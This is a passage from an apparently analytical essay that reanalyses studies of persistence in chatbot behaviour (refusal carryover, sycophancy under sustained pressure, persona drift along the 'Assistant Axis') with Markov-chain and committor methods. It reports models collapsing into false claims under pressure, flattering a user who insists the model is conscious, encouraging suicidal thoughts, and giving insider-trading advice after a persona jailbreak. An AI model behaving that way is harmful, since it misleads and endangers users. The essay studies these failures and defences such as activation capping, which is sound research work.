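In their summary for general readers, Simhi and colleagues write that earlier responses create a "geometric trap" inside the model. To measure it, they recorded the model's hidden activations at the first token of each response, averaged them separately for responses with and without the behavior, and calculated the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78.

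This correlation is real, but the researchers' next experiment makes it unlikely that the angle keeps the model in a mode. When they shuffled the questions so that neighbors were unrelated, the angles barely changed, but the refusal traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04, and the mean trace over all six datasets fell to 1.06. The wide angle for refusal therefore isn't enough to keep a model refusing. It may only reflect that refusals start with different words from answers.

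Simhi and colleagues also measured how far the activations rotated when the behavior changed. They rotated 94% of the way on SORRY-Bench, where persistence was strong, but only about half of the way on TriviaQA, where it was weakest. The SORRY-Bench result is unexpected if the model was trapped, because one would expect the rotation to stop short. Simhi and colleagues call these results mixed and don't claim that the geometry causes the persistence.

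"Trap" also suggests that a model stays in the same state for a long time, and a one-turn transition matrix is poor evidence of that. The paper plots how quickly each chain approaches its long-run shares over many turns, but it calculates these curves from the one-turn eigenvalue. Nobody has checked whether the timescale levels off at longer lags.

The estimated timescale would probably rise at first. Simhi and colleagues found that a behavior was more likely to continue if it had also appeared two turns back, and that the reply three turns back had some influence. This could be due to real memory, differences between conversations, or label errors. If 6.5% of the refusal labels were wrong at random, a true timescale of about seven turns would appear to be 1.8 turns. For now, the paper's term "carryover" seems a better description than its other term, "trap".

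### The same question after a different reply

A model may refuse a request because it has just refused another one, or because the two requests are alike. Ordering the requests by similarity makes the second explanation plausible. The earlier chatbot with two topics had no memory, yet its second eigenvalue was 0.64, higher than either refusal figure here. Shuffling the requests can't separate the two explanations, because it removes both the similarity between consecutive requests and the coherent context.

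Simhi and colleagues therefore ran a control with Llama 3.1 8B. They cut each dataset to 200 questions, so that each question came up in many conversations, and kept only the questions that had followed both kinds of reply. They then checked whether the model's response to a question depended on the reply just before it.

The paper doesn't include traces for this control, but we can add the two probabilities it reports for each dataset. The row labels look swapped compared with the main table, but this doesn't affect the sum.

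| Behavior and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, correct suggestion | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, wrong suggestion | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

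The paper describes the control as consistent with its main results. All the traces are still above 1, but the refusal figures are much smaller. Taken at face value, similar questions account for about 70% of the excess over 1 on SORRY-Bench and 90% on Do-Not-Answer. The remaining refusal timescales are only 0.6 and 0.3 turns. For sycophancy, similar questions account for about 40% of the excess in one dataset and under 10% in the other. Sycophancy may therefore depend more than refusal does on what the model has just done.

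These percentages are rough. The first two columns average three models, while the last describes one. The control also excludes any request that Llama refuses along with everything similar to it, because such a request never follows a compliant reply. The requests that remain are surrounded by borderline ones, where the previous reply probably has more influence than usual, so the effect across all requests could be even smaller.

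Other features of the control could bias the result in either direction. With only 200 questions to choose from, neighboring questions are less alike, which may weaken real carryover. A question may also have followed nine refusals but only one compliant reply, and unless these counts are balanced within each question, some of the similarity effect remains in the 1.17.

Another table in the paper supports the view that the request matters most. Among harmful requests that Llama received more than once, only 10% on SORRY-Bench and 16% on Do-Not-Answer were refused in one conversation and answered in another. The rest got the same kind of response every time, although responses to a request that came up only twice had little chance to vary. Llama always picked its most likely token, so the differences between conversations must come from the context.

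### Two copies that learn to agree

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, which Simhi also led, two copies of a model argue for ten rounds over a choice, such as whether an AI should charge $200 an hour for solving world hunger. Each copy gets a persona that favors one option and privately states its choice at the end of each response. The researchers tested three open models on five datasets, with up to 300 scenarios for each combination, and analyzed the conversations that began in disagreement.

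A two-state chain predicted the share of pairs agreeing in each round with an average error of 7.06 percentage points. The error was 6.26 points for a chain that also used the previous label, and 12.22 points for a constant rate.

This is a weak test of what happens in individual conversations. Suppose a third of pairs never agree, while the others reach agreement with probability 0.3 per round and never go back. A two-state chain fitted to ten rounds would give every disagreeing pair a 12.5% chance of agreeing in the next round, and would wrongly predict that all pairs eventually agree. Yet its average error over the nine rounds after the first would be 6.5 points, compared with 11.6 for a constant rate. These errors are close to the published ones, so the published fit can't rule out such a mixture.

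Some pairs seem to behave this way. Google's Gemma 4 12B still disagreed with its copy at the end of about 61% of conversations, compared with 18% for Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. The researchers also grouped conversations by how an internal measure of agreement changed over time. For most combinations of model and dataset, the conversations formed a single group in which the measure rose. For the rest, mostly from Gemma, they split into one group in which it rose and one in which it stayed flat.

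The labels also miss a change when two disagreeing copies switch sides in the same round, because they still disagree afterwards. Both copies switched in the same round at least once in 48% of Ministral's conversations. A four-state chain that recorded each copy's choice would show these switches, but the researchers decided against one because options A and B mean something different in every scenario.

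For the internal measure, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize agreement from the model's hidden activations and used it to score every response. Within a conversation, this score changed direction on 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and dataset. A series of independent random numbers would change direction two thirds of the time, so in a single conversation the score is hardly steadier than noise. Averaged over many conversations, the score mostly rose along with the agreement rate.

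One result suggests that two states are too few. After a copy switched to its partner's side, its activations still differed from those of copies that had agreed from the start, but the difference shrank over the next three rounds. "Just agreed" and "settled into agreement" may therefore be separate states, like the two kinds of compliance in the earlier invented example.

An older study, *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), relies on the same kind of average. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated a challenge such as "Are you sure?" nine times. They fitted a chain with two states, correct and incorrect. When the challenge was "Think again", the chain predicted accuracy at turn 10 to within 0.4 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

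He and colleagues also use the chain to calculate the accuracy a model would eventually reach. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, when repeatedly asked "Are you sure?", this was 26%, down from 41% on the first turn. The lowest accuracy they observed in ten turns was 36%, so the 26% is an extrapolation well beyond the data. It assumes the transition probabilities stay the same however often the user repeats the question.

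### Is refusal a dead end?

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that refusal is an absorbing state within a single reply. Under this assumption, once the model has written something like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," it either stops or continues to refuse. The theory doesn't cover what happens after the user's next message, so it doesn't imply that a model that has refused once will never comply later.

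The main theorem is about training steps, not turns in a conversation. It assumes that each step makes refusal more persistent, and states that after enough steps the probability of leaving refusal becomes as small as one likes. In the worked example, the probability of staying in refusal starts at 0.7. Under the update rule it would pass 1 at the sixth step, so it has to be rescaled to remain a valid probability. The theorem doesn't show that any existing chatbot has become this unlikely to leave refusal.

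In the conversations Simhi and colleagues studied, about one refusal in ten was followed by a reply that didn't refuse, so refusal is clearly not an absorbing state between turns. Compliance was less persistent than refusal, with 30% to 33% of compliant replies followed by a refusal. Runs of compliance still lasted about three turns, compared with the 1.3 or 1.4 turns expected if replies were independent.

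These figures give little support to jailbreak lock-in, but they don't rule it out. The user in these conversations asks separate questions and never builds on an earlier concession. A reply without a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. For example, Qwen answered a question about Bloomberg's confidential data security with a general description of common practices. The researchers also began each of these conversations with a sample refusal, which may have encouraged more refusals.

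Salmani and Lewis's long conversations with a persistent user are a better setting for studying lock-in. Someone could use the transcripts to count how often a model returned to refusing.

### Sycophancy under sustained pressure

Newer benchmarks test current models in longer arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who keeps arguing for a false claim. Each conversation ended when the tested model asserted the claim as a general truth, which they call a collapse, or after 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12.

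For the four commercial models in the benchmark, 25% to 51% of conversations about 100 questions with false premises had collapsed by turn 5, depending on the model, and 65% to 97% had collapsed by turn 25. The models resisted better on 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, where 20% to 62% of conversations had collapsed by turn 25.

We can use the published totals to estimate the average risk per turn that a conversation collapses if it hasn't already. The table gives these estimates for the commercial models on the false premises, excluding cases where the model didn't give the correct answer at the start.

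| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% |

For most models, the risk falls as the argument goes on. As with movers and stayers, this could simply be because some false premises are easier to resist than others. Either way, a single exit probability would fit these conversations badly.

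Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, because its risk doubled after turn 5. A mixture of conversations with constant risks can't explain this increase. Either the earlier pressure made later pressure more effective, or the simulated user found better arguments over time. Gemini's later figures are unreliable because only seven conversations were left after turn 10.

The collapse rate depends heavily on how the user behaves. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with fixed scripts from an earlier benchmark, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%.

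They also read the models' reasoning at the moment of collapse, where it was available. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model and type of question. An analyst who labeled only the reply would therefore record a change of mode that often did not appear in the reasoning.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues tried to apply more realistic pressure in *FIGS* (2026). Each simulated user sends five messages about everyday matters such as work and family. Across eight models, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7%, although its replies often became cold. Studies of persistence should therefore keep the system prompt fixed.

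Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds over the conversation, because 94% of the failures they cite come after the first reply. But with five replies, 80% of failures would come after the first even if every reply were equally likely to fail. The most common failure, abandoning a position under pressure, also can't happen in a first reply. The judge gives each conversation one score, based on its worst turn, so the results don't show whether a model that gave in stayed that way.

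*SPINE* has the same gap. Its conversations stop at the first collapse, so it measures how long models hold out but not how long they remain sycophantic afterward. Continuing every conversation to turn 25 would be an easy fix. For DeepSeek's false-premise questions alone, that would add about 1,700 turns after a collapse, enough to estimate how often the model returns to the correct answer while the user is still arguing.

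## Is persona drift a jump between modes or a gradual slide?

Most studies of persona drift report an average over many conversations. If the average has moved 30% of the way to a new persona, it could mean that 30% of the conversations have switched completely or that every conversation has moved 30% of the way. The average is the same in both cases, but modes exist only in the first.

### Different processes, same curve

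Let 1 stand for the original persona and 0 for the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation with one chatbot has a 0.05 probability per turn of jumping from 1 to 0 and then stays there. Each conversation with a second chatbot moves 5% of the remaining distance to 0 on every turn. The average position after t turns is 0.95ᵗ in both cases. Conversations with a third chatbot drop to 0.70 within a few turns and stay there. Suppose also that each measurement in the table has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10.

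| | Average after 7 turns | Average after 15 turns | Standard deviation after 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Slides | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Levels off | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The jumping conversations form two peaks, near 1 and near 0, with hardly any at the average of 0.70. Two peaks of similar size are visible only if the gap between them is more than about twice the standard deviation of the noise. If the scores are noisier than that, real modes merge into one broad hump.

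Behavior scores pooled across conversations could have two peaks because there are two kinds of user, even if no conversation ever switches modes. A single wide peak could come from conversations that slide at different speeds. To tell whether a chatbot has modes, we therefore have to look at how behavior changes within single conversations. If there are modes, most of the change should happen within a turn or two, with long flat stretches before and after. Some conversations should also return to an earlier mode, and they should stay in each mode long enough to measure.

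The suspected causes of drift don't show whether it is gradual or sudden either. Ko and Geiping cite an early finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who had copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other and saw significant drift within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suggested that the model attends less and less to its original instructions as the conversation grows. This decline could make behavior change gradually, but it would produce a sudden change if the model drops its persona once attention falls below some threshold.

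### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed measurements of persona drift use the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's hidden activations. To find it, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five differently worded instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, using only responses that a judge model rated as in character. The axis runs from the average activations for the fully played characters to the average for the model's ordinary answers.

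In a principal component analysis, the characters varied most along a similar direction. Reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. Moving the model's activations along this axis also changed its behavior. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo.

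They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They wrote five user backgrounds for each subject and 20 topics for each background, which gave 100 conversations per subject. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. Every tested model drifted strongly in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which model played the user.

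The main curves plot the average position at each turn. They show that drift is common in some subjects, but either jumps or gradual slides could produce the same curves. The later averages also include fewer conversations, because some ended before turn 15.

Lu and colleagues also published a few individual conversations, which look more like slides. In the one where Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts, its position fell slowly as the user grew more attached to the model. Qwen's position fell as a user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious, then stayed low while Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." But the researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, and the users also escalated slowly, which would produce a slow slide if the position simply follows the user's messages.

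The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results can both hold. If each message completely determined the position, and successive positions had a correlation of 0.8, the latest message would explain only 10% of the variance in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message.

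The higher figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis pooled all four subjects and a message that revealed only the subject would already predict the position fairly well. One could test whether the model's earlier persona matters by adding its previous position to the prediction within a single subject. If that didn't improve the prediction, any persistence would come from the user's messages.

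A single axis can also hide a mode, because two very different personas can share a position on it. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but that a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers afterward. The position is still a useful warning sign. Across 2,750 opening turns with different characters, it had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers on the next turn.

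To limit drift, the researchers developed activation capping. They set a minimum position τ and, whenever the activations h fell below it along the axis v, moved them back up to it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. If the position is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. They applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis affects behavior. But capping holds the model in place, so it can't show whether a model that had drifted would stay there or come back by itself.

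### One level with noise around it

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift doesn't keep growing but settles at an equilibrium. They measure how far a model's probabilities for the next token differ from those of GPT-4.1, which they treat as a reference for staying on task. This divergence D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Their model of how it changes is

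D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder.

The tests used two tasks. In one, a model had to rewrite a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, a model played a customer of an online shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated but didn't grow steadily in either task. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings by 16% to 27%.

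To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise.

The equilibrium, −a/b, is the level of divergence where the expected change is zero. A negative slope b has been interpreted as a restoring force that pulls the model back, but pure noise also gives a negative slope. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed level, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be −1. Adding 1 to the slope gives the share of a deviation that remains at the next turn, which corresponds to an eigenvalue.

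| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Share surviving one turn | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

We calculated the fourth column from the published slopes. Most of the slopes are close to −1, so deviations show little sign of lasting even one turn. The last row can't describe an equilibrium, because deviations would change sign and grow by 44% every turn. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated equilibrium rose with reminders, although the paper reports a consistent fall.

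All of these estimates are rough. Every published rank correlation is a value that seven pairs of numbers can produce, so each line seems to be fitted to only seven points, the changes from one turn to the next over eight turns. With so few points, the standard error of a slope near −1 is about 0.4.

In molecular simulation, this corresponds to a particle fluctuating around the bottom of a single energy well, with one preferred level and no other to jump to. But a straight-line fit can't reveal a second level. For a chatbot that is always at either 0 or 1 and switches with probability 0.05 per turn, the fitted slope would be −0.10 and the estimated equilibrium 0.5, a level the chatbot never occupies. The steep slopes in the table are weak evidence against slow-switching modes like these, and only for this measure and these short tasks.

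### A persona that keeps fading

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that persona drift reached no equilibrium within 28 messages. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four messages, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed the symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Ratings fell fastest at the beginning but were still falling at the end.

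The paper suggests that the two studies may disagree because people in shopping or airline conversations keep mentioning the goal, whereas the friend never repeated the student's description. If so, whether drift levels off depends partly on the other speaker.

The spread of the scores gives a rough test for jumps. Without interventions, the standard deviation was 7.7 at the first rating and 6.4 at the last, so nearly every conversation must have changed, but this doesn't show how abruptly. The conditions in which researchers corrected the model are more informative, because the average score moved only part of the way to the level reached without intervention. If each of those conversations had either kept its persona or lost it completely, the final scores would be a mixture of the initial scores and the final scores without intervention. We calculated the spread of that mixture.

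| Intervention | Final average | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Full persona repeated, fixed schedule | 13.2 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
| New instruction based on recent behavior | 18.9 | 8.9 | 11.7 |

In two of the three conditions, the spread is clearly too narrow for complete jumps, so many conversations must have ended somewhere in between. Repeating the full persona gave almost exactly the spread that jumps would produce. But the results combine four models and both a strong and a moderate version of the persona, so repetition may have worked well for some models and badly for others. A histogram for each model and version would be much more informative than these standard deviations.

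### Separate regions for separate models

Ko and Geiping's debates between copies of a model provide whole trajectories. In each debate, one copy had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it, on one of 20 controversial topics ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. In embedding space, conversations with different models started close together and then separated.

The separation score, which would be 2 for identical regions, ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano to 4.08 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is convincing evidence that Gemini has a distinct region, but not that Nemotron does.

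The controls support some lasting differences between models. The same general pattern appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, in selected debates repeated with three random seeds, and with another embedding model. However, these regions aren't points that all debates converge on. For five of the eight models, the spread across topics was larger at the end than at the first turn.

Even perfectly separated regions wouldn't show that any one model has several modes, just as simulations of two different proteins wouldn't show a transition between their shapes.

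Pairing different models comes closer, because it can move a model out of its usual region. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's endpoint moved along the line toward its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 27%. Claude's partners also commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude often does.

This percentage can exaggerate the partner's influence, because endpoints vary from one run to the next. If a model's debate with its copy happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, another run would probably end closer even without the partner's influence. The distance between the two models' endpoints avoids most of this problem. It shrank by 24% on average, so at least some of the influence is real, but the change ranged from a 68% decrease for two OpenAI models to a slight increase for Grok 4.1 and Gemini.

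These measurements use only the endpoints, so the model could have moved toward its partner in one step or over 20 turns. The partner was also present throughout, and a region that a model occupies only under its partner's continued influence is not a mode of that model. Testing for a mode would require replacing the partner with a copy of the model and measuring how long the change lasts.

### Spiritual bliss and other endings

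The "spiritual bliss" pattern looks more like a mode than anything in the debates does, because the conversations end so far from where they began. Anthropic described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model in May 2025. It appeared mainly when two copies talked freely, but also in automated tests where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of the test conversations reached the state within 50 turns. If the chance of entering it were the same on every turn, that chance would be about 0.3%.

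The chance of a switch is probably not constant, because the conversations pass through philosophy and mutual gratitude before they reach the symbols. These could be three short-lived modes in a fixed order, or stages of one continuous slide. Ko and Geiping describe a proposed explanation in which each copy repeats the other's positive tone slightly more strongly. Such a process can look sudden even if it is smooth. Suppose spiritual language starts at 1% of the words and grows by 30% per turn. It would still be below 5% after six turns but above half after 15.

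Newer models' self-conversations end differently. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes another set of them. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of that experiment, seven models each had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with varied openings. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35% of Claude Opus 4's. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. *Section 7*, from the same set of notes, reports that half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty and 55% ended in coherent loops of comments about the exchange.

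These shares are the best hint so far that one model can have several modes, because conversations with the same model had different main topics. But each conversation received only one label, and the different openings may have led to the different topics.

In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), Bricknell looked for several states within DeepSeek V3 by giving it 1,000 long conversations from a public collection and asking at the end of each which part of the conversation felt "most alive". The embeddings of the answers formed five clusters. A simple classifier could partly predict the cluster from the conversation, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and they produced a cluster of "sensual" answers. The clusters may therefore mostly reflect what the conversations were about. Because the model answered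 only once per conversation, the data can't show whether it switched states during one.

### Do any conversations come back?

Very few published conversations show a model leaving a drifted state. In the clearest, from Lu and colleagues, the user began by telling Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen started far from the Assistant end and gave unethical advice for several turns. The user then asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen gradually returned to its normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

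Lu and colleagues regard this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". Qwen's return does show that the drifted state wasn't absorbing. But the user's questions brought Qwen back, so we can infer little from its return about how long the persona would have lasted under unchanged conditions. The position also rose and fell with the type of question, as one would expect if it depended mostly on the latest message.

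Qwen refused the fake passport request in some runs and complied in others, even though all the runs had the same history. If it was on the boundary between two modes, it should keep refusing later requests in the first group and keep complying in the second. If the uncertainty was limited to that one request, the two groups should behave alike a few turns later.

The evidence from self-conversations is mostly anecdotal. In an informal experiment that paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok 4.1 Fast, the models invented rituals together until Claude remarked that they were probably stuck in a loop. Grok carried on, and the conversation later dwindled to near silence. This could be an exit from one mode into another, but one case is not enough to estimate an exit probability.

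Even a lack of exits from the bliss state could be informative. If, say, 180 transcripts each spent ten turns in the state and none left it, the 3/N limit would put the mean stay above 600 turns. Anyone with the transcripts could count exits by marking where the state begins and looking for a later return to ordinary conversation.

### A reanalysis that could decide

Lu and colleagues' therapy-like and philosophical conversations are probably the best existing data for testing whether drift has modes. Each tested model had about 300 conversations on each subject. A researcher could calculate the position of every reply instead of averaging the conversations. Each subject and each of the three simulated users needs a separate analysis, because pooling them could by itself create two peaks in the distribution of positions.

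The most useful plot would show how the model tends to move from each position. Dongre and colleagues' straight line is too simple to show this, but dividing the positions into bins and averaging the change in each bin would work. Sorting replies by their position at turn t and measuring the change from turn t+1 to turn t+2 keeps noise from looking like a restoring force, because noise that is independent from turn to turn then averages out.

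| | Gradual slide | Single equilibrium | Two modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions at a given turn | One peak that keeps moving | One peak that stops moving | Two peaks that change in size |
| Average movement | Away from the Assistant at every position | Toward one level | Toward the nearer of two levels |
| Single conversations | Many small steps in one direction | Fluctuation around the level | Long flat stretches with sudden steps |
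| Returns to the Assistant range | Rare | Only as noise | Occasional, after long stays |

Only longer conversations can distinguish a slide that hasn't finished by turn 15 from a slow approach to an equilibrium. Modes should be easier to detect. If a model left the Assistant range with probability 0.05 per turn and returned with the same probability, 300 conversations of 15 turns would contain about 47 returns, enough to estimate the return probability to within about 15%. If the return probability were 0.005, there would be only about six returns.

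If the plot shows two levels, the researcher should repeat it after subtracting the position that the latest user message predicts. If two levels remain, that would suggest that the model's own history keeps it in the persona. If they disappear, the modes may come from the user's behavior or from the conversation as a whole. Replaying the same user messages many times would separate these possibilities more clearly. Lu and colleagues already replayed conversations this way to test capping, and found that capping didn't greatly disrupt the conversations.

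Ko and Geiping's debates allow a similar test with a measure that is easier to interpret. After every turn, each model rated its agreement with six statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it during the debate. In each of those debates, one could check whether the rating crossed the midpoint in a single turn or gradually over ten turns, and how often it crossed back.

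## Which turn tips a conversation, and what brings it back?

An implied timescale measures how slowly the effect of a system's starting state fades, but a developer may have a narrower question, such as whether a chatbot that has begun to hedge will go on to comply. Making the whole system relax faster may not speed up the transition of interest. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, when Rosta and Fadhluddin optimized for the fastest relaxation, the transition they were watching became slightly slower. When they minimized the average time for that transition instead, it became 947 times faster.

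### Which mode comes first, and how soon

The committor is the probability that a trajectory starting from a given state reaches one chosen mode before another. The mean first-passage time is the average time a trajectory takes to first reach a chosen mode. Both can be computed from the transition matrix by solving a few linear equations. Here is a transition matrix for an invented chatbot.

| Now | Refuses | Hedges | Partly answers | Complies |
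|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Partly answers | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Let q be the probability of complying before refusing. It is 0 if the chatbot is already refusing and 1 if it is already complying. In any other state, it equals the average of its values one turn later:

qᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ qⱼ.

For this chatbot that gives two equations:

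q(hedges) = 0.60 q(hedges) + 0.20 q(partly answers)

q(partly answers) = 0.20 q(hedges) + 0.40 q(partly answers) + 0.40.

The solution is 0.40 for hedging and 0.80 for a partial answer. So a hedging chatbot is more likely to go back to refusing, and the conversation tips when the chatbot gives a partial answer.

The mean first-passage time m to compliance follows the same logic, except that every turn adds 1:

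mᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ mⱼ,

with m = 0 once the chatbot complies. The answers are 35 turns from refusing, 25 from hedging and 10 from a partial answer. A stay in refusal lasts only 10 turns on average, but 60% of the departures end in another refusal, so reaching compliance takes much longer than leaving refusal.

Transition path theory uses the committor to study the trips that go from one mode to the other without turning back. The flow of such trips from state i to state j is

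πᵢ q⁻ᵢ Tᵢⱼ qⱼ,

where πᵢ is the long-run share of time in state i and q⁻ᵢ is the probability that a system now in state i was last in the starting mode rather than the target. The invented chatbot has only one route to compliance. If it could also get there through a short story, without hedging, the flows would give the share of switches that took each route. *Following the Committor Flow* (2025) describes the committor as widely regarded as the most informative single number for tracking a transition.

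### The trouble with one matrix

These equations are exact for a Markov chain, but modes and microstates usually group different situations together. Aaron Dinner and Jonathan Weare write in the roundtable that early attempts to get committors from Markov state models had large uncertainties, which they attribute mainly to how the models treated the boundaries of the two modes.

Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026), in *Markov state models revisited*, show that unlimited data doesn't remove the bias. Their example is a particle on a row of eight positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, with probability 1/3 each, except that at either end it stays put with probability 2/3. They merge neighboring positions into four pairs and build a transition matrix from perfect equilibrium data. By our calculation from their matrices, the particle takes 60 steps on average to get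 from the first pair to the last, but the four-state matrix gives 36. The true probability of reaching the first pair before the last is 0.70 from the second pair and 0.30 from the third, while the matrix gives 0.67 and 0.33.

The passage time is too short because the matrix gives equal weight to both positions in a pair. A particle that has just entered the second pair from the left is at position 3 and still has to cross position 4, so the matrix overestimates its chance of moving forward. The same error could occur with chatbots, since a hedge right after ten refusals is probably closer to refusal than the average hedge.

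Long lag times cause a separate error. Suppose a chatbot hedges, then refuses, and is hedging again five turns after the first hedge. At a lag of five turns, an ordinary count records a move from hedging to hedging and misses the refusal in between. For the invented chatbot, this error raises the estimated committor for hedging from 0.40 to 0.45 and the estimated passage time from refusal to compliance from 35 turns to 39.

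Dinner and Weare's remedy is to stop each trajectory when it first enters either mode. Their stopped operator S replaces the value of any function f one lag time later with its value at the stopping point, if that comes sooner:

Sf(x) = E[f(x at time min(τ, τ*)), starting from x],

where τ is the lag time and τ* is the time of first entry into either mode. The true committor satisfies Sq = q at every lag, so stopped counts would give 0.40 and 0.80 for our chatbot whatever lag the analyst chose. The method doesn't require detailed balance, and the analyst can start trajectories wherever they are most informative, both of which suit conversations. Dinner and Weare report committors within 10% of reference values.

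Stopping doesn't correct for badly merged states, however. With a lag of one step, it changes nothing in the eight-position example. Zuckerman's remedy is to build a second matrix from directed data, in which every trajectory that reaches the target B restarts in the source A. If π_B is the share of time that this recycled process spends in B, then

mean first-passage time = τ/π_B − τ.

In the example, the share is 1/61, which gives the correct 60 steps. The formula needs only the long-run shares, so it works even when the merged states don't have the Markov property. *Unbiased estimation of equilibrium, rates, and committors from Markov state model analysis* (2021) explains that ordinary data are unsuitable because they include trajectories that leave the target and re-enter it without returning to the source.

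Aristoff and colleagues compute the committor from both matrices. They divide each state's share of time in the directed data by its share at equilibrium, then scale the results so that the source has a value of 1. This recovers 0.70 and 0.30. But their derivation assumes detailed balance, which conversations probably violate, so only the passage-time formula is safe to apply to chatbots.

### A hundred continuations from every turn

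If the lag is long enough for every trajectory to reach one of the two modes, Dinner and Weare's method reduces to counting how many reached each mode first. Chatbot researchers can do this directly by copying the transcript at each turn, continuing it 100 times with the same simulated user, stopping each continuation when it reaches either mode, and recording the share that reached each one. Continuations that reach neither mode within the allowed length need their own category.

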